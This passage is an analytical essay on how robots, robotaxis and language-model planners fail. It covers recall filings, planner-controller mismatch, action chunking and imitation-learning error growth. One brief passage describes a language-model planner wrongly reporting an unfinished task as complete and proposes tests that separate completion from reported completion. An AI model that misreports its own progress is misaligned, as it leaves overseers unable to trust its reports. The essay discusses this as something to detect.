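Some contact is acceptable, such as driving over a plastic bag instead of braking hard on a freeway, so a planner needs to estimate how much harm contact would do. If that estimate is wrong, even a perfect forecast won't help. In the earlier calculation, if the software gave a collision a penalty of 2 instead of 100, swerving would score better than braking whatever the other car was likely to do.

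A wrong estimate of this kind seems to have contributed when an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024, while pulling over at low speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
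- Perception gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- Nothing else nearby would have made the vehicle steer clear.

The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of the harm that contact would cause. Since perception produced the score, a team that classifies failures by layer might record a perception error. An engineer looking for a missed detection would then probably find none, because the software had detected something but scored it too low.

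Waymo updated both the software and the map for all 672 vehicles. Either update might be enough to prevent the collision, so testers should try the new software with the old map and the old software with the new map. If they test only the two updates together, the new map could hide a software repair that doesn't work until a vehicle meets a pole that the mappers overlooked. The filing gives no results from such tests. With the old software and map, only one of the 16 combinations of the four conditions should end in a collision. Running all 16 would check Waymo's diagnosis as well as its repair.

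Waymo's flooded-road defect may be another ranking error. According to NHTSA, the vehicles slowed for water they had detected but did not stop. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that a flood in San Antonio swept away an empty robotaxi, which was later recovered.

Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, and it gives the sensors more time to judge the water. Driving on makes sense only if the water is very probably passable. For example, driving through slowly might carry a penalty of 1 if the lane is passable and 200 if it isn't, while stopping carries a penalty of 10. Stopping then has the lower expected penalty when the chance of an impassable lane exceeds about 4.5%. A planner that stopped only when that chance exceeded 50% would drive into floods far too often.

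A vehicle can also make the opposite error and stop for water it could have driven through safely. FOX 7 Austin describes a Waymo vehicle that blocked traffic in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road, while human drivers got through in the next lane. The water may have been deeper in the robotaxi's lane, so the stop wasn't necessarily wrong. Stopping is riskier on a fast road, where another driver may hit the stationary car. That could explain why the defect is limited to higher-speed roads, though Waymo hasn't confirmed it.

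The full remedy was still under development in mid-May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). A test of it should vary the water's depth and the road's speed limit, record where the vehicle stops, and include shallow puddles to catch software that stops at every wet patch. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that robotaxis also drove past ramp-closure signs. Ranking errors may also have contributed to this closed-lane defect.

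One kind of wrong action can have several causes. On 26 August 2025, a Zoox robotaxi made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By 5 December, Zoox had found 62 cases, none of which led to a collision, in which its vehicles crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near an intersection.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) is unusual in naming causes: mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected changes of route, and poorly executed attempts to avoid blocking cross traffic. The mislabelling is a perception error. If a robotaxi mistakes a car waiting at a light for a double-parked one, the sensible rule of steering around double-parked cars can put the robotaxi in the wrong lane. When trying to avoid blocking cross traffic, the planner had to weigh one violation against another.

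Zoox released a partial repair on 7 November and another update on 19 December. The filing doesn't break down the 62 crossings by cause, so an outsider can't tell how many each update should have prevented. An operator in this position should assign a cause to every crossing before the repair, then compare the counts for each cause before and after.

### When a language model writes the plan

A language model's list of steps for a robot can go wrong in several ways. For the instruction "put the cup in the dishwasher", the list may include a dishwasher that the kitchen doesn't have (an invented object), leave out opening the door (a missing step), or have the robot grasp the cup while the gripper is still holding a plate (an unmet precondition). If the cup slips and the model outputs that the task is complete, the failure goes undetected.

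In *EmbodiedBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several open models, on 1,128 simulated tasks. They classified errors only for GPT-4o, using 110 failed runs. Sixty of these runs came from household tasks, in which the model chooses from skills such as "find", "open" and "pick up".

In the household tasks, planning errors made up 55% of the total, reasoning errors 41% and perception errors 4%. Missing steps accounted for 23%, and invalid actions, such as those with an unmet precondition, for 22%. In another 17%, the model did not detect mistakes in its own record of actions, and in 13% it stopped too early because it wrongly classified the task as complete. When the model had to specify the gripper's position and angle directly, perception errors rose to 33% and planning errors fell to 44%.

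These percentages are shares of failures, not failure rates. GPT-4o failed 43.7% of the household tasks, so missing steps caused about 10% of all its attempts to fail. That estimate is rough because, with a sample of 60 failures, a measured share of 23% is compatible with a true share from about 12% to 34%. Yang and colleagues also sampled ten failures from each group of tasks, even though GPT-4o failed more often in some groups than in others.

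In *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), GPT-4o had missing-step errors in 25.3% of cases, hallucinations in 1.3% and actions unsuited to the object in 1.0%. Letting the model replan cut missing steps to 14.1% and raised task success from 65.2% to 77.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the model correcting missing steps after execution had revealed them.

The low rate of hallucination depends on the tasks. *HEAL* (2025) tried to make models invent objects in a simulated home, and nearly all of them did so most often when the task contradicted the scene. Testers should therefore include requests for things that aren't there. If a task involves a dishwasher and the kitchen has none, the correct response is to report that it's missing. A benchmark whose tasks can all be completed doesn't test for this response.

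Vague instructions also change the mix of errors. *REI-Bench* (2025) compared instructions that name an object explicitly with ones that refer to it only implicitly. With GPT-4o-mini as the planner, the share of plans that omitted a required object rose from 7.1% to 46.2%, while execution errors fell from 47.9% to 29.5%. The benchmark counts each failure once, so a plan that omits a required object can't also count as an execution error, and the drop doesn't mean that the model got better at execution. The overall error rate rose from 55.0% to 75.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 53.1% to 77.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model.

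All these error rates are for models released in 2024, so they are not estimates for current planners. The categories are still useful for deciding what to test.

Simulated benchmarks probably understate how often failures go undetected. In the household tasks, the model receives text feedback on whether each action was valid and why it may have failed. When Yang and colleagues removed this feedback, success on the basic tasks fell by about 10% for GPT-4o and 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Removing the images instead barely changed GPT-4o's score, which was 56.3% with them and 58.0% without. GPT-4o was relying mainly on text, but a physical robot gets no such feedback unless its own software can detect a failed grasp. *EmbodiedEval* (2025) reports that a model that misjudges the result of an action can circle aimlessly or pick up the same object repeatedly.

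Asking another model to diagnose a failure works better for plans than for movements. In *Robobench* (2025), the best model at diagnosing planning errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.74, about the same as the human score of 80.67. For execution errors, such as a gripper in the right place but at the wrong angle, the best model scored 43.71 and most scored between 15 and 27. People scored only 47.30, so the task is hard for them too. A force sensor in the gripper may detect a dropped cup more reliably than a better model using the same images.

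An experimenter can test for undetected failure by taking a cup out of the gripper halfway through the task and observing what the planner does next. Each run's record should show separately whether the robot completed the task and whether it reported completion. A robot that reports an unfinished task as complete is harder to supervise than one that reports that it is stuck, but both score zero on task success.

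Ordinary software can catch some of the other errors before the robot moves. It can compare every object in the plan with the list of objects that perception found. If an object isn't on the list, either the planner added an object that isn't there or perception missed a real one, and the camera images should show which. The software can also track simple facts, such as "gripper empty" and "door closed", update them after each planned step, and reject the first step whose preconditions don't hold. In the dishwasher example, it would stop the plan at the closed door. It would still accept a plan that puts the wrong cup in the dishwasher or requires the arm to reach too far.

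## Checking that the controller can carry out the plan

Planner-controller mismatch occurs when the controller or the machine cannot carry out a plan as the planner assumed, even if the plan suits the scene. It differs from choosing the wrong one of several feasible plans. The usual causes are a planner that uses too simple a model of the machine, a delay between sensing and acting, layers that update at different rates, actuators that reach their limits, and a high-level planner that calls a skill the robot can't use in that situation.

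To identify the cause, an investigator needs three records on one time axis: the planned trajectory, the controller's commands and the measured motion. If a command stays at its maximum while the vehicle drifts off the plan, the vehicle has reached a limit. If the commands stay within their limits and the vehicle follows the plan late, the likely cause is delay. If the logged position matches the plan but video shows the vehicle out of place, the fault is in localisation.

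Public records rarely contain all three, so outsiders can seldom identify this failure. None of the recall filings discussed so far lists it, and several leave the cause field blank. Zoox gave other causes for its robotaxis' lane crossings, though the wide right turn one made in August 2025 looks from outside like a failure to hold the planned curve. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that the failure is rare. The better-documented examples come from a Mars helicopter, a test truck and a group of humanoid robots.

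### A turn that the tyres can't hold

Many planners treat the vehicle as a simple shape that can follow any smooth curve, because a simple model makes planning fast. Suppose such a planner sends a car round a bend with a radius of 20 m at 15 m/s, about 34 mph. The lateral acceleration it needs is

*v*²/*r* = 15²/20 = 11.25 m/s²

If the tyres can provide only 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the car has to slow to √(8 × 20), or about 12.6 m/s. If it enters the bend at 15 m/s anyway, the tightest circle it can drive has a radius of about 28 m, and after one second it is 1.5 m outside the planned path. Steering harder won't help, because the tyres are already at their grip limit.

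A planner that includes the real limit would brake before the bend. At 3 m/s², slowing to 12.6 m/s takes about 11 m. Braking and turning share the same grip, so if the car is still braking at 3 m/s² in the bend, only √(8² − 3²), or 7.4 m/s², remains for turning, and the highest safe speed drops to 12.2 m/s. On a wet road where the tyres can provide only 5 m/s², the highest safe speed is 10 m/s even without braking, so a planner that always uses the dry-road limit will produce plans that the car cannot follow in the rain.

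A feasibility check can catch such a plan before the car starts to follow it. Ordinary software calculates the acceleration and steering rate that the trajectory requires at each point, compares them with the vehicle's limits, and confirms that the trajectory starts where the vehicle actually is. The check takes little computation, but it relies on an estimate of grip, which may be wrong. If it rejects a plan, the vehicle has no new one to follow, so the system needs a slower alternative or a fallback ready.

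Replanning corrects small departures from the plan, but it can make this failure worse if every new plan uses the same wrong model. A car that has run wide needs a tighter curve to get back to its lane, so the second plan may be harder to follow than the first. In the log, the required acceleration rises from one plan to the next while the steering command or tyre grip stays at its limit.

Testers can drive progressively tighter bends at a fixed speed, on dry and wet surfaces, and record the distance between the planned and actual paths. The distance should stay small until the planner slows the car. If it grows before then, the planner's limit is too high. The test would miss this in a simulator that overestimates tyre grip.

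### Acting on old information

At 15 m/s, a car with a 0.2 s delay travels 3 m on old information. In the example above, it would start braking 3 m late, so it would need to detect the bend 14 m ahead instead of 11 m.

Software can compensate for a known delay by predicting where the car will be 0.2 s from now and planning from there. If the delay varies between 0.1 and 0.3 s, that prediction can be wrong by 1.5 m in either direction. The correction also depends on accurate timestamps.

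Wrong timestamps nearly brought down Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter, during its sixth flight on 22 May 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* explains that the controller adjusted the helicopter's motion 500 times a second, using an estimate of that motion from its inertial unit. A camera took 30 pictures of the ground each second to correct the estimate. For each picture, the software used the timestamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples should appear, then compared the prediction with the picture.

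About 54 seconds into the flight, the system lost one picture, and all later pictures arrived with inaccurate timestamps. The software began correcting errors that didn't exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees. NASA's account doesn't give the size of the timing error, but if it was one picture interval (33 ms), the helicopter would have moved about 13 cm at its planned speed of 4 m/s. The controller sent about 17 commands between pictures, so each bad correction affected many commands.

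The planned route was flyable throughout, so this was a timing fault, not a planning error. Ingenuity landed within about 5 m of its target. Its designers had given the controller enough stability margin to tolerate timing errors, and the software ignored the camera during the final descent. Testers can measure such a margin by dropping one image in a closed-loop simulation, shifting the later timestamps by increasing amounts, and recording the shift at which the machine starts to oscillate.

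A much older command caused an accident on a highway in Tucson, Arizona, on 6 April 2022. A self-driving test truck from TuSimple veered left and scraped a concrete barrier before the safety driver regained control. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) relays the Wall Street Journal's account of an internal company report, according to which someone in the cab hadn't properly rebooted the driving system before engaging it, and the truck carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. At 65 mph, a truck covers 2.7 miles in that time.

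TuSimple called this human error. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University told the newspaper that common safeguards would have prevented the crash. They said the system should have refused to engage when it wasn't working, ignored commands even a few hundredths of a second old, and never allowed such a sharp turn at 65 mph. The two explanations are compatible because, if the published account is right, either avoiding the operator's mistake or having any one of the three safeguards would have prevented the crash.

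The feasibility check described for the car in the bend also guards against sharp turns. With a limit of 3 m/s², for example, it would reject any curve at 65 mph with a radius below about 280 m. The age limit has to suit the message. A few hundredths of a second is reasonable for a steering command, but a trajectory that covers the next several seconds can safely be older. TuSimple said it had added automated checks. According to The Truckers Report, it also said the federal truck safety regulator had cleared it without penalties. Neither statement includes evidence that the new checks work.

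### Joint limits and hot motors

The clearest account of a planner whose model is too simple comes from legged robots. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects reports from teams in a contest run by a US defence research agency, with finals in 2015. The tasks included driving a car, getting out of it, opening a door, using a drill, crossing either rough terrain or debris, and climbing stairs.

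Atkeson's team used Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. A planner updated the robot's steps about once a second using a simplified model of the robot, and a controller with a full model of the joints computed the motion for the next instant. When the robot stepped down, its rear ankle could reach the limit of its range. When a leg straightened, the knee reached a position from which the controller could no longer move the body freely. The planner's simplified model included neither problem, so the planner could not account for them when choosing steps.

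Limiting joint acceleration in the controller was usually not enough. A controller that considers only the next instant may react to an ankle limit too late to change the step. The team worked around this by adding penalties that grew as a joint approached its limit, taking shorter steps and pushing off with the toes.

Atkeson and colleagues also considered more general remedies. Replanning often with a complete model took too much computing, and giving the controller some information about the longer-term plan brought no significant improvement. The team was still exploring a simple short-range planner that would run a thousand times a second.

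Atlas's forearm motors also overheated and shut down automatically, which the team later thought it could have avoided by planning for temperature. A fixed torque limit in the planner isn't enough, because a hot motor may be unable to make a movement that it made easily ten minutes earlier. In the log, a sudden loss of torque after a long rise in motor temperature would point to overheating.

The teams wrote these reports about their own robots and didn't count how often a mismatch between plan and controller caused a failure. Atkeson and colleagues found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast, but the top six teams all made major operator errors. One robot fell after its estimate of the ground's height was off by 4 cm, which is a perception error. Falls with different causes may look alike on video, so popular compilations of robots falling are poor evidence of why they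 fell.

Monitoring during execution can catch some movements that the planner wrongly treated as feasible. In a rehearsal, the protective cage around Atlas's head caught on a door frame as the robot stepped sideways. The controller detected an unexpected sideways force and delayed lifting the foot, keeping both feet on the ground. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes the wider approach: the controller detects a possible catastrophe, stops the current behaviour and lets a remote supervisor intervene.

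### Adding a proven margin around obstacles

Engineers often enlarge obstacles in the planner's map by a guessed margin, to allow for a machine that doesn't follow its plan exactly. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, replaced the guess with a guaranteed bound on the tracking error, the distance between the plan and the machine. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in *FaSTrack*, a later paper with the same short title, supplied fuller proofs and extended the method to bounds that grow with time. It works as follows:

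1. Engineers write a simple model for planning and a more realistic one, the tracking model, which includes the machine's limits and disturbances such as wind.
2. Before the machine operates, a computer solves a chase between the two. The planning model moves in the way that is hardest to follow, the disturbance is as bad as the engineers allow, and the tracking model follows as well as it can. The largest gap that can arise is the tracking error bound.
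3. In use, the planner enlarges every obstacle by this bound and plans with the simple model.
4. Any controller can operate the machine while the gap is small. Near the bound, a stored controller from the chase calculation takes over.

If the bound is *B*, the machine will avoid every obstacle as long as its plan stays more than *B* away from them all. Any planner can use the bound, because it doesn't depend on the route. Chen and colleagues tested the method in three simulations. The variables in each model are quantities such as position, speed and angle.

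| Machine and planning model | Bound | Observed error | Advance computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with 5 variables, planned with 3 | 0.065 (no unit given) | Below 0.05 under the stored controller | About 23 hours |
| Drone with 10 variables, planned as a point that changes speed instantly | 0.9 m | Below the bound in worst-case wind | About 12 hours |
| Drone with 8 variables, planned as a point with limited acceleration | Grows with time, from 1.11 m | Below 0.45 m along one axis | About 30 hours |

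The drone with 8 variables always used less than half of its smallest margin along the measured axis. Such caution can rule out routes and lengthen flights. With a bound of 0.9 m, the planner treats any gap narrower than 1.8 m as closed, even before allowing for the drone's own width. In the third simulation, using the growing bound instead of a constant one shortened the flight from 14.6 to 13.4 seconds.

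The guarantee holds only under its assumptions, which include perfect sensing and a correct tracking model. In the second simulation, wind could change the drone's velocity by no more than 0.1 m/s in each direction, so the guarantee does not cover stronger gusts. If the position estimate can be wrong by 0.3 m, the margin has to grow by at least that much.

The direct calculation is also limited to about five variables. Chen and colleagues could use it for the drones only because the drones' models split into independent parts with at most four variables each. A humanoid's joints affect one another, so its model is much harder to split.

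Testers can compare the bound with the tracking error logged on the physical machine. One reliable reading above the bound shows that an assumption behind it is false, perhaps because a motor has worn or a command arrived late. Readings below the bound support it but don't prove it, because the worst combination of wind and manoeuvre may not have occurred.

### Joins between action chunks

Delay is also a problem for VLAs, which are too slow to compute each movement separately and so predict actions in chunks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) used a VLA called π0.5 that predicts 50 actions at 20 ms intervals, or one second of motion. In the standard method, the robot carries out the first 25 actions and then waits for the next chunk.

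The model and the network connection took about 90 ms, which implies that the robot stood still for about 15% of the run. With 200 ms of extra delay, the share rises to 37%. The pauses also cause a distribution shift, because they make the robot move differently from the demonstrations it learned from.

To avoid the pauses, the model can compute the next chunk while the robot finishes the current one. The new chunk is then based on an old image and may follow a different strategy. If the old chunk moves the arm over an obstacle and the new one moves it underneath, switching halfway requires a sudden jump. Averaging the two chunks makes the jump smaller but can steer the arm into the obstacle. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that chunks can fit together badly even when the robot waits between them, though computing them during motion makes the problem worse.

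Real-time chunking makes the new chunk fit the old one. If computing the new chunk takes *d* steps, the robot will carry out the next *d* actions of the old chunk in the meantime. The method freezes those actions and has the model fill in the rest, much as image software fills in a missing part of a picture. It also pulls the following actions towards the old chunk, but less and less strongly, so that the arm can respond to the new image without jerking. If a chunk has *H* actions and the robot carries out *s* of them before switching, *d* can't exceed *H* − *s*. With *H* = 50 and *s* = 25, the longest tolerable delay is 25 steps, or half a second.

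Black and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot with six tasks, including lighting a candle and folding laundry. They ran ten trials of each task for every workable combination of method and delay, for a total of 480. They measured throughput, the share of a task completed per unit of time.

| Method | 100 or 200 ms of added delay |
|---|---|
| Wait between chunks | Throughput fell steadily as the delay rose |
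| Average overlapping chunks (two versions) | The arms shook so much that the robot's protective stop triggered |
| Real-time chunking | No loss of throughput |

Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, but its lead was statistically significant only with added delay. It finished tasks sooner even when the researchers left the pauses out of the timing, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes. The benefit was large in the candle task, the only one that allowed no second attempt. Ten trials per task and condition are too few for firm conclusions about any single task.

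The method adds computing time, raising the model's share of the delay from 76 to 97 ms. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) removed this extra computation by simulating delays during training. In simulation, the new version succeeded more often than the original at delays of two steps or more. On physical robots making espresso and building boxes, the average delay fell from 135 to 108 ms. The researchers claim better performance on these tasks in the paper's introduction, but in the results section they report only that the two versions performed about equally. The training covered delays of up to 200 ms, so a connection that pushed the delay higher would put the model in conditions it hadn't trained on.

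A robot can switch smoothly between chunks of actions and still be acting on old information. With a delay of 16 steps and 25 actions per chunk, the last action before each switch relies on an image that is 0.8 s old. A cup sliding at 10 cm/s would have moved 8 cm in that time. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) also points out that an uninterrupted stream of actions doesn't guarantee quick reactions, smooth movement or success. Quoted delays can also be too low. *Masked Action Chunking*, for example, leaves out the time the camera takes to deliver an image.

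The problem may grow, since *FutureRTC* (2026) predicts that delays will increase as VLAs get larger and more of them run on remote computers. A tester should therefore add delay in steps, move the target at random moments, and log the age of the image used to choose each action and any jump in joint velocity. Jumps that cluster at the joins between action chunks suggest that chunking is the cause, while smooth motion towards the target's old position suggests stale information.

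### Calls to skills the robot lacks

A high-level planner can produce a sensible list of steps that includes one the robot can't perform. For example, it may tell the robot to grasp a cup that is out of reach, too wide for the gripper, or on the side of a broken arm. Atkeson's team had this problem when its Atlas robot used a drill. A two-handed method was more robust when both of the robot's electric forearms worked, but they rarely did at the same time, and the team later called its two-handed methods a big mistake.

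A robot may be able to perform a skill in one position but not a few centimetres away. Holding a 2 kg pan 0.8 m from the shoulder takes about 16 N·m of torque, but only half that at 0.4 m. If the shoulder motor has 12 N·m to spare after supporting the arm, the robot can lift the pan close to its body but not at full reach. A planner can't distinguish these two cases if its model records only that the robot has a "lift" skill.

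To prevent this, each skill should check before it starts whether the hardware, in its current state, can handle the object's position, size and weight. If the check fails, the skill should return the reason to the planner. With a reason such as "out of reach", the planner can add a step that moves the robot closer. If it receives only "failed", it may call the same skill again.

Ma and colleagues argue that checks before execution can't be enough, because small differences in pose, contact or material can make a safe action dangerous. For example, a camera may not show that the pan is full of water. The robot also has to compare the measured force with the expected force as it starts to lift, and put the pan down if the two don't match.

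Testers can build pairs of tasks, one just inside and one just outside a limit such as reach, weight or gripper width, and repeat them with one arm switched off. They should count how many infeasible calls the planner makes, how many of those the check stops, and how many feasible calls it rejects. The last count is needed because a check that rejected every call would prevent all infeasible movements, but the robot would do no work.

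## Errors that accumulate over long tasks

Even when a robot can carry out every step of its plan, a small error in one step can make the next one harder. Suppose an arm learned to put cups in a sink by copying a person's demonstrations, a method called behaviour cloning. It grasps a cup a centimetre too high, and the cup tilts. The person never tilted a cup, so the training data contain no example of what to do next. The arm's next action is more likely to be wrong than its first, and another error takes it further from the demonstrations.

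As its errors accumulate, a robot causes its own distribution shift, which only a closed-loop test can reveal. Skilled demonstrators make the shift worse because someone who never fumbles a cup doesn't show the robot how to recover from a fumble.

### How fast the errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out the worst case for a policy that learns by imitating an expert. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a share ε of the states that the expert visits. The policy's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most ε*T*². The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps and can spoil up to *T* steps.

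Suppose a policy has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from one. It spends an average of 3.7 steps off course in a 20-step task and 12.8 in a 40-step task, about three and a half times as many. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would average 0.4 and 0.8 steps off course, so doubling the length of the task would only double the number of steps off course.

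Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy run, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

With DAgger, the policy learns from states that its own mistakes produce, such as a tilted cup. Its extra loss over a task of *T* steps is at most about *uT*ε, where ε is the error rate on the states in the collected data and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. This bound grows in proportion to *T* only if *u* stays the same as tasks get longer. Nudging a cup meets that condition, but breaking one may spoil every remaining step, which makes *u* as large as *T* and the bound proportional to *T*² again. DAgger also needs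 an expert to label the new states with the correct actions, and people find it much easier to steer a robot arm than to name the correct movement for a photograph.

Later theory showed that plain copying can do better than the first bound suggests. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) assume that the policy can represent the expert exactly, that one network chooses the action at every step, and that training uses the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving the expert's action a low probability. Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with the task's length if the total reward has a fixed scale, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A longer demonstration gives the same network more examples, so ε can shrink as *T* grows. If every step carries its own penalty, the total extra penalty grows in proportion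 to *T*. Without further assumptions, collecting corrections as DAgger does can't improve on this in the worst case.

Imitation is harder for robot arms than for programs that choose words or chess moves, because a policy can copy those choices exactly, while a copied continuous movement is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that, as tasks lengthen, the error when the policy controls the robot can become exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. This can happen even if the expert moves smoothly and the effects of a disturbance would die out on their own. Demonstrations that all follow nearly the same path don't show how the expert would respond to leaving it, so the learned response may push the arm further away. An error of 0.1 mm that grows by 10% at each step is under 1 mm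 after 20 steps but about 12 mm after 50, enough to miss a cup's handle.

That result covers any method that learns only from expert data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy that responds only to the current state. It doesn't apply if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the path. It also doesn't always apply to policies that commit to chunks of actions or choose actions partly at random, which may help explain why such policies are popular in robotics.

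### What recovery is worth

Let *p* be the chance of an error at each step, and *r* the share of errors from which the robot recovers. If steps are independent and any unrecovered error ruins the task, a task with *T* steps succeeds with probability

(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*T*

If a task has 20 steps, each with a 98% chance of success, and the robot can't recover from errors, it completes the task 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time. If it recovers from half its errors, each step causes the task to fail only 1% of the time, and the success rate rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 40 steps, the figures are 45% and 67%. Recovering from half the errors therefore improves the success rate as much as preventing half of them, and may be easier.

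In practice, the steps of a long task are not independent. In a simulated test from Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmarking study of vision-language-action models (VLAs), the model π0 picked up a blue cube about 75% of the time when that was the whole instruction, but only about 35% of the time when the instruction was to put the blue cube on a red one. Multiplying the success rates of separately tested skills would have overestimated its chance of completing the longer task.

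Testers can measure how much earlier steps harm later ones by placing the objects by hand where they should be halfway through the task, running the second half, and comparing its success rate with that of full runs that reach halfway. If the second half succeeds 90% of the time from the arranged state but only 60% after the robot's own first half, the first half is leaving errors that the halfway success check doesn't detect. Testers can measure recovery by moving an object such as a cup by 1, 2 and 4 cm during a run and counting how often the robot still finishes. Accumulating error appears in the log as a growing distance between the robot's state and the nearest state in the demonstrations.

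### Where robot arms fail first

Zhang and colleagues also tested four policies on a physical two-armed robot, the ALOHA Mobile. Three of them, π0, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, were VLAs. The fourth, ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), is a smaller policy that takes no instructions and learns one task at a time. The table shows the two best policies under conditions like those in training.

| Task | Demonstrations | ACT | π0 | Average time of π0's successes |
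|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a dish with a sponge | 100 | 86% | 87% | 15 s |
| Take the lid off a pot and put a sponge in | 100 | 85% | 83% | 21 s |
| Unzip a bag | 100 | 22% | 67% | 25 s |
| Fold a pair of shorts twice | 200 | 0% | 52% | 70 s |

OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B stayed below 30% on every task. The study reports 50 trials for each combination of task, model and condition, which can produce only even percentages, so rates such as 87% and 83% are impossible. Either the trial counts or the rates are wrong, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

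π0's success falls as the tasks get longer. A constant chance of failure per second that fits the dish (87% after 15 seconds) would give 52% after 70 seconds, exactly the rate for folding shorts. The match is probably luck. Cloth is harder to handle than a dish, and with 100 demonstrations, the number used for the other tasks, no model ever folded the shorts.

The researchers replayed synchronised logs and videos from several cameras and assigned each failed trial to one class based on its earliest causal error. Their percentages come from 180 failures in physical and simulated trials combined.

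| Class | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 32% | The gripper closes beside the sponge |
| Release or placement | 18% | The gripper opens before the sponge is over the pot |
| Drift | 15% | The first fold is uneven, and the arms lose their place on the cloth |
| Wrong instruction | 10% | Told to put the sponge in the pot, the robot cleans the dish |
| Faults inside the model | 25% | A wrong depth estimate, bad timing, or a misread phrase |

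When objects had moved, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B still moved the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time, but many grasps then failed because of a small misalignment, in one example less than a centimetre. A tester who looked only at the success rates might conclude that these models couldn't find the objects.

The last class in the table overlaps with the others, because a wrong depth estimate inside the model can cause a missed grasp, so two people could classify the same trial differently. The 180 cases are also a small share of all failures. At 50 trials per combination, the success rates imply about 1,750 failures on the physical robot alone, roughly ten times as many.

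Drift is the failure class closest to accumulated error, but its 15% share doesn't measure how much accumulation contributes to failures. If the arm grasps the shorts off centre and drifts further with every fold, the earliest-error rule classifies the trial as a "grasp" failure. That label doesn't show how far the error grew afterwards, so investigators should also record the step at which the task became impossible to complete. ACT's action chunks were designed to limit compounding error, but drift and unstable second grasps were its main failures under unfamiliar conditions.

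### How often robot arms recover

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) counted recoveries as well as failures. The SO-101 is a cheap tabletop arm with loose joints and imprecise motors, so small errors are frequent. Yu and Qiu trained ACT and three VLAs on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks: moving a pen, sorting blocks by colour, packing snacks into a box, and putting a pen in a holder. Each model attempted each task 20 times, for a total of 320 trials.

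One classification has four types of failure. In an unstable grasp, the robot misses or drops the object. In a repetition loop, it repeats movements without making progress. In a state mismatch, it carries on as if a failed step had worked, for example by moving an empty gripper to a box. In a precision misalignment, it does everything else correctly but misses a narrow target.

They then counted state mismatch as a semantic failure, meaning a wrong understanding of the scene or task, and averaged the rates of unstable grasps and repetition loops to get the rate of execution failures. The third and fourth columns show percentages of each model's failed trials.

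| Model | Successes in 80 trials | Semantic | Execution | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 27 | 98% | 93% | 2 of 31 (6.45%) |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 70% | 94% | 1 of 31 (3.23%) |
| Wall-X | 41 | 62% | 100% | 8 of 39 (20.51%) |
| π0.5 | 45 | 46% | 91% | 8 of 26 (30.77%) |

Execution failures are common in all four models, while semantic failures are much rarer in π0.5 than in ACT. Zhang and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with grasp, release and drift errors making up 65% of failures, and wrong instructions and misread language about 16%. The two studies define the categories differently, so their results agree only roughly.

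A single failed trial can also include both semantic and execution errors. A robot that drops a snack and then moves its empty gripper to the box has made an execution error followed by a semantic one. Yu and Qiu write that each failed trial gets a single main class, but ACT's shares add up to 300%, so most trials must have received several. In the packing task, every failed trial of every model had an unstable grasp, a repetition loop and a state mismatch. Because these labels don't record which error came first, an engineer can't use them to decide whether to improve the gripper or the robot's check that it is holding something.

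ACT and SmolVLA differ by only one recovery, and two recoveries in 31 errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 21%. Together, those two models recovered from 3 of 62 errors, while the other two recovered from 16 of 65. That gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but errors within one task tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the errors were independent.

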